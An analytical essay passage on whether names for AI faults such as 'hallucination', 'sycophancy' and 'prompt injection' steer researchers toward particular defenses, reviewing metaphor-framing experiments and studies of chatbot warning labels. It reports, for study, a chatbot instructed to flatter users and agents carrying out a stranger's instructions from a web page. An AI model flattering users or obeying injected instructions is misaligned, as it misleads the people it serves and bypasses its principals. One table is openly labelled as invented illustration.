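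Some of the increase may come from how the test works. An abstract with more sentences about a model has more chances to include a human-like one. If each sentence had an independent 6% chance of being human-like, an abstract with seven sentences about a model would count as human-like 35% of the time, and one with eight would 39% of the time. The field's vocabulary has also changed. The verbs most typical of human-like sentences include "hallucinate", "mislead" and "understand", but also "train" and "prompt", which are ordinary technical terms. A rise in research on prompting could therefore raise the score even if researchers were no more inclined to treat models as people.

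The counts do not show which defenses the researchers who wrote those papers chose. Ibrahim and Cheng rely on examples for that part of their argument. They suggest that describing faults such as sycophancy and hallucination in psychological terms "may constrain our solution space". For instance, a developer who thinks of a model as a flatterer might try to fix it with prompts about independence or self-assertion.

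That is possible, but the main research on sycophancy was broader. Researchers also changed training examples, reward signals and internal activations, none of which requires treating a model as a person who lacks confidence. Ibrahim and Cheng's evidence on hallucination is also mixed. They cite Peiqi Sui and colleagues, who argued that false output can be valuable in storytelling, as an alternative to seeing it only as an error. But Sui and colleagues called it "confabulation", another word from human psychology, so they developed this alternative while still describing models in human terms.

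### Why rising counts fit every account

If papers about hallucination and papers about retrieval both became more common after 2022, the counts alone would not show why. The word "hallucination" may have led researchers to look for missing sources, or it may have attracted summarization specialists who already checked text against a source. It is also possible that ChatGPT's false answers prompted the research, whatever people called them.

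Kostikova and colleagues note that many topics stabilized in the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and as other major models were coming out. New systems, new users and new researchers arrived at the same time, so researchers cannot use a graph of paper counts to separate their effects from the effect of a name. Searching for only one name adds to the problem because it leaves out papers about the same fault under another name, which would be the most useful comparison.

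### Designing a better test

Outside AI, one method with two names had a divided literature. Engineers and social scientists usually say "agent-based modeling" for simulating a population through the behavior of its members, while natural scientists usually say "individual-based modeling". In *How new concepts become universal scientific approaches*, Vincenot (2018) traced citations between the two groups and found that they had once been largely separate, which hindered the exchange of methods, but were gradually merging. According to Kyoto University's *When sciences come together* (2018), the two literatures had visibly begun to fuse by 2015, after about 12,000 publications, and only six papers were key to this. The groups also belonged to different disciplines, so the names may have reflected the separation without causing it.

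A similar study of AI faults would also need to record defenses. Researchers could do the following:

1. Choose a fault they can describe without naming it, such as an agent carrying out a stranger's instructions from a web page.
2. Find papers that use the same benchmark or cite the same early work, whatever they call the fault.
3. Replace each name with a meaningless code, much as McDermott suggested for parts of programs, and have people classify the fault and the defenses that each paper proposes or cites.
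4. Record the date, the type of system and the authors' field.
5. Compare papers that use different names, before and after a dated renaming.

The date could be December 2025, when the NCSC described a model as a "confusable deputy". The table's percentages of papers that propose containment are invented.

| Papers by | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups that adopted "deputy" | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
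| Research groups that kept "prompt injection" | 15% | 35% | +20 points |

Containment became more common by 25 points in the first row, where the name changed, but also by 20 points where the name stayed the same, perhaps because agents had gained more tools. The new name might explain the 5-point difference. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if they were already changing at similar rates before the renaming.

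If papers that use different names for a failure still propose different defenses when their authors come from the same field and work on similar systems, that would favor the view that names steer researchers toward particular defenses. If the difference disappears within each field, that would suggest the name mattered, if at all, by attracting different people to the problem.

A small effect would be hard to detect. By conventional statistical standards, finding a 5-point effect in this example would take about 2,400 papers in each of the four combinations of group and period, and 2,400 is roughly the number of ACL limitation papers in the entire survey by Kostikova and colleagues. A 20-point effect would take only about 150 papers per combination.

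Authors also choose their own terms. A researcher who already favors containment may call the problem a confused deputy for that reason, in which case the preference for a defense led to the name. It would help to follow the same authors over time, or to study a name change that someone else made. For example, OWASP replaced System Prompt Leakage with Hidden Context Exposure, and most companies that use its list did not choose the new name. But OWASP also broadened the category, so a change in companies' defenses could come from the new definition as easily as from the new name.

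## Experiments on whether labels change people's judgment

Randomized experiments can separate the effect of a name from the effects of the new products, attacks and researchers that usually appear at the same time. When participants are randomly assigned to read different words, a consistent difference in their answers should come from the words. These experiments have found small and sometimes disputed effects on the remedies people choose. In the experiments about AI, labels changed people's opinions of a system more clearly than their behavior.

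### A beast or a virus

In the best-known test, from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), 485 university students read a short report on crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, with the same crime statistics in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into "enforcement" (measures such as more police or harsher sentences) and "reform" (finding the causes of crime or improving schools and the economy).

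Thibodeau and Boroditsky then varied the design with people they recruited online.

| Design | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor in several phrases | 74% | 56% |
| Metaphor in a single word | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but people first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
| People chose which of four issues to investigate | 40% | 22% |
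| The same choice, with the metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

The third row suggests that a word has to describe the problem to affect people's judgment, and that thinking about beasts or viruses is not enough. The fourth row is the closest to research because people were choosing what to find out next. If a name affects that choice, what people learn could reinforce the name's framing. The metaphor had no detectable effect when it came last, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret the facts that follow.

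Only 3% of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report. Most named the statistics, and excluding the 3% did not change the result. This fits Schön's view that people seldom notice when such metaphors influence their thinking, which is why the test of stated reasons is not enough on its own to establish whether a metaphor affected someone's judgment.

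### One disputed answer

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. They followed the design of *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 follow-up, in which people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem" and also tested reports without phrases that could have reinforced either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened".

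In the first two experiments, people ranked the policies before and after reading, and they moved toward enforcement whichever version they read. The first three experiments had about 250 people each, which gave them less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. Steen and colleagues scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reforms) to 2 (both enforcement). The averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

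Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs and community outreach, was in the wrong category. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. They combined the comparable part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new experiment of their own, for a total of 876 people.

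| First choice of policy | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| More street patrols | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Longer prison sentences | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Neighborhood watch and outreach | 20.3% | 31.6% |
| Education and after-school programs | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Welfare programs and jobs | 23.9% | 17.9% |

If neighborhood watch counts as enforcement, 54% of the "beast" readers and 61% of the "virus" readers chose enforcement, the opposite of the original finding. If it counts as reform, the figures are 34% and 30%, as the theory predicts. The new ratings are a reasonable basis for counting it as reform, but a gap of four points could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The gap was statistically significant only in a model that adjusted for age, sex and politics, and that model's estimate for men was close to zero. "Beast" readers were also somewhat more likely to choose welfare and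 jobs, which does not fit the theory.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment without the disputed option. Of 521 people who chose between patrols and education, 61.0% preferred patrols after "beast" and 53.4% after "virus". A standard measure of effect size for such results is:

*w* = √(χ² / *N*)

The effect size *w* is √(χ²/*N*), where *N* is the number of people and χ² measures how far their answers differ from what we would expect if the word had no effect. For the first experiment in 2011, *w* is √(13.94/455), or about 0.18, and for the 2015 experiment it is √(4.24/521), or 0.09, about half as large. The 2011 paper described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 experiment, answers differed by 22 points between the parties and by fewer than 8 between the metaphors.

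In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) put the original study's open question to 115 people. People who read the "beast" version proposed enforcement more often, but the difference was significant only when the researchers used a one-sided test and excluded the 26% of answers that mixed both approaches equally. It was not significant under the original study's full method.

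Research on persuasion also suggests that the typical effect is small. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, combined earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and a change in attitude. The choice of language therefore accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in attitudes. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a single new metaphor appeared early in a message about a familiar subject. "Hallucination" met few of these conditions for AI researchers, who had used the word for years before ChatGPT, although it may have seemed new to the public.

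A metaphor may also work through more than one word. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis) compares metaphors in individual words with metaphors that shape the logic of a whole message, using 91 effects from studies with 34,783 participants. A similar distinction applies to prompt injection. Someone can use the term without thinking about databases, but the StruQ paper uses the comparison with databases to argue for its design.

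### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions of language models in general. They assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or one of three videos under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions that could connect with people. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities.

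People who watched the companion video rated models' capacities at 2.76 on average, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They attributed more thought and emotion to models, but no more bodily capacities. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. But the companion video's viewers did not trust the models' output more. Their average trust was 4.31, compared with 4.77 among people who watched the tool video.

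Nine months later, the researchers tested behavior with 604 new participants. After watching the videos, people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply said both that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there was completely banned.

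The companion video again changed beliefs, but it did not change how much people relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups differed by only about two percentage points. Freire and colleagues describe another study in which people who attributed more knowledge and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to accept its advice, while those who attributed more emotion to it were slightly less likely to. The companion video increased both kinds of belief, so their effects on reliance might have canceled out.

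The machine video affected behavior in one situation, when Theta contradicted itself. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. This extra caution would not necessarily make people more accurate, because half of those replies reached the right conclusion. The video also explained how a model generates text, which a name such as "hallucination" does not do, and that explanation may have mattered more than presenting the model as a machine.

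### Who is responsible for harm

Wording can also affect blame. According to Freire and colleagues, Petersen and Almor found that describing AI systems as agents or as instruments influenced how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. This matters for defenses because someone who holds the creators responsible has a reason to demand audits or new laws. But two people who blame the same company could still disagree about whether it should retrain its model or restrict the model's tools.

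### Warning people about flattery

A warning label is itself a defense, so testing one shows whether describing a fault to users protects them from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. They had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. They published their study plan in advance.

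One group saw no label. A second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI and not human. This banner had no detectable effect on any measure. A third group read a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth read the same warning and a statement that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the differences between each of the last two groups and the unlabeled group, in standard deviations.

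| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

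Even the largest of these effects is small. A change of −0.18 would move a typical person from the middle of the unlabeled group to about its 43rd percentile.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warning labels can change how people perceive a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection. They suggest that this influence may depend on people feeling understood and cared for, which the labels did not change. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. The researchers recommend improving the model itself, for example by having it ask questions before validating the user's view.

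The gap between perception and influence is less certain than the paper's title implies. The warnings reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, similar amounts, but only the first effect was statistically significant. For the shorter warning, the results are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.19 in people's belief that they were right. That is more than 0.15, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so a useful effect remains possible. There is stronger evidence that the longer warning does little to help repair the conflict, since the results rule out an improvement of more than about 0.09.

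The banners described the behavior in plain words and never used the word "sycophancy", so the experiment also did not test the effect of that name. The description probably gave participants more information than the name would have.

### From the public to engineers

The experiments with videos and warning labels did not vary the name of a fault or test the people who build defenses. Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded people with specialist knowledge of AI or computer science. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) used realistic scenarios to survey 960 US adults about faults. Participants were widely aware of faults that appear in a system's output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of problems in how developers collect and use data. The survey did not compare different names for the same fault, so it cannot show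 whether a name changes whom people blame or which remedy they prefer.

Labels may influence engineers less than the public because engineers know how a model produces text and can test a defense before adopting it. In the crime experiments, the metaphor also had no detectable effect when people had already read the facts. This suggests that the word "hallucination" may have less influence on an engineer who understood language models before hearing it than on a student who learns the word first.

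Labels may mislead even experts. Freire and colleagues cite an argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and others that calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" has led experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable research. This is a criticism of the field's work, not a randomized test of experts' judgment.

A name can also affect specialists' work without changing what they believe. A researcher who dislikes the word "hallucination" may still have to report results on a hallucination benchmark or apply for money from a program that uses the word. If the benchmark compares answers with a document, the researcher has a reason to build a defense that does the same. Kim and colleagues surveyed researchers who had written hallucination papers and found that specialists' practices can differ from their beliefs.

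A more direct experiment would give engineers identical records of a false answer and randomly call it a "hallucination", a "fabrication" or an "error". The engineers would say who was responsible, how far they trusted the system, and how they would divide a repair budget among retrieval, retraining and abstention. If the names changed a choice between two repairs by as much as the metaphors changed choices in the 2015 crime experiment, the researchers would need about 660 engineers per name for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers could also randomly assign each engineer a benchmark that either checks answers against documents or rewards abstention. If the engineers' budgets depended on the benchmark but not on the name, that would suggest names matter to specialists mainly through the tests built under those names.
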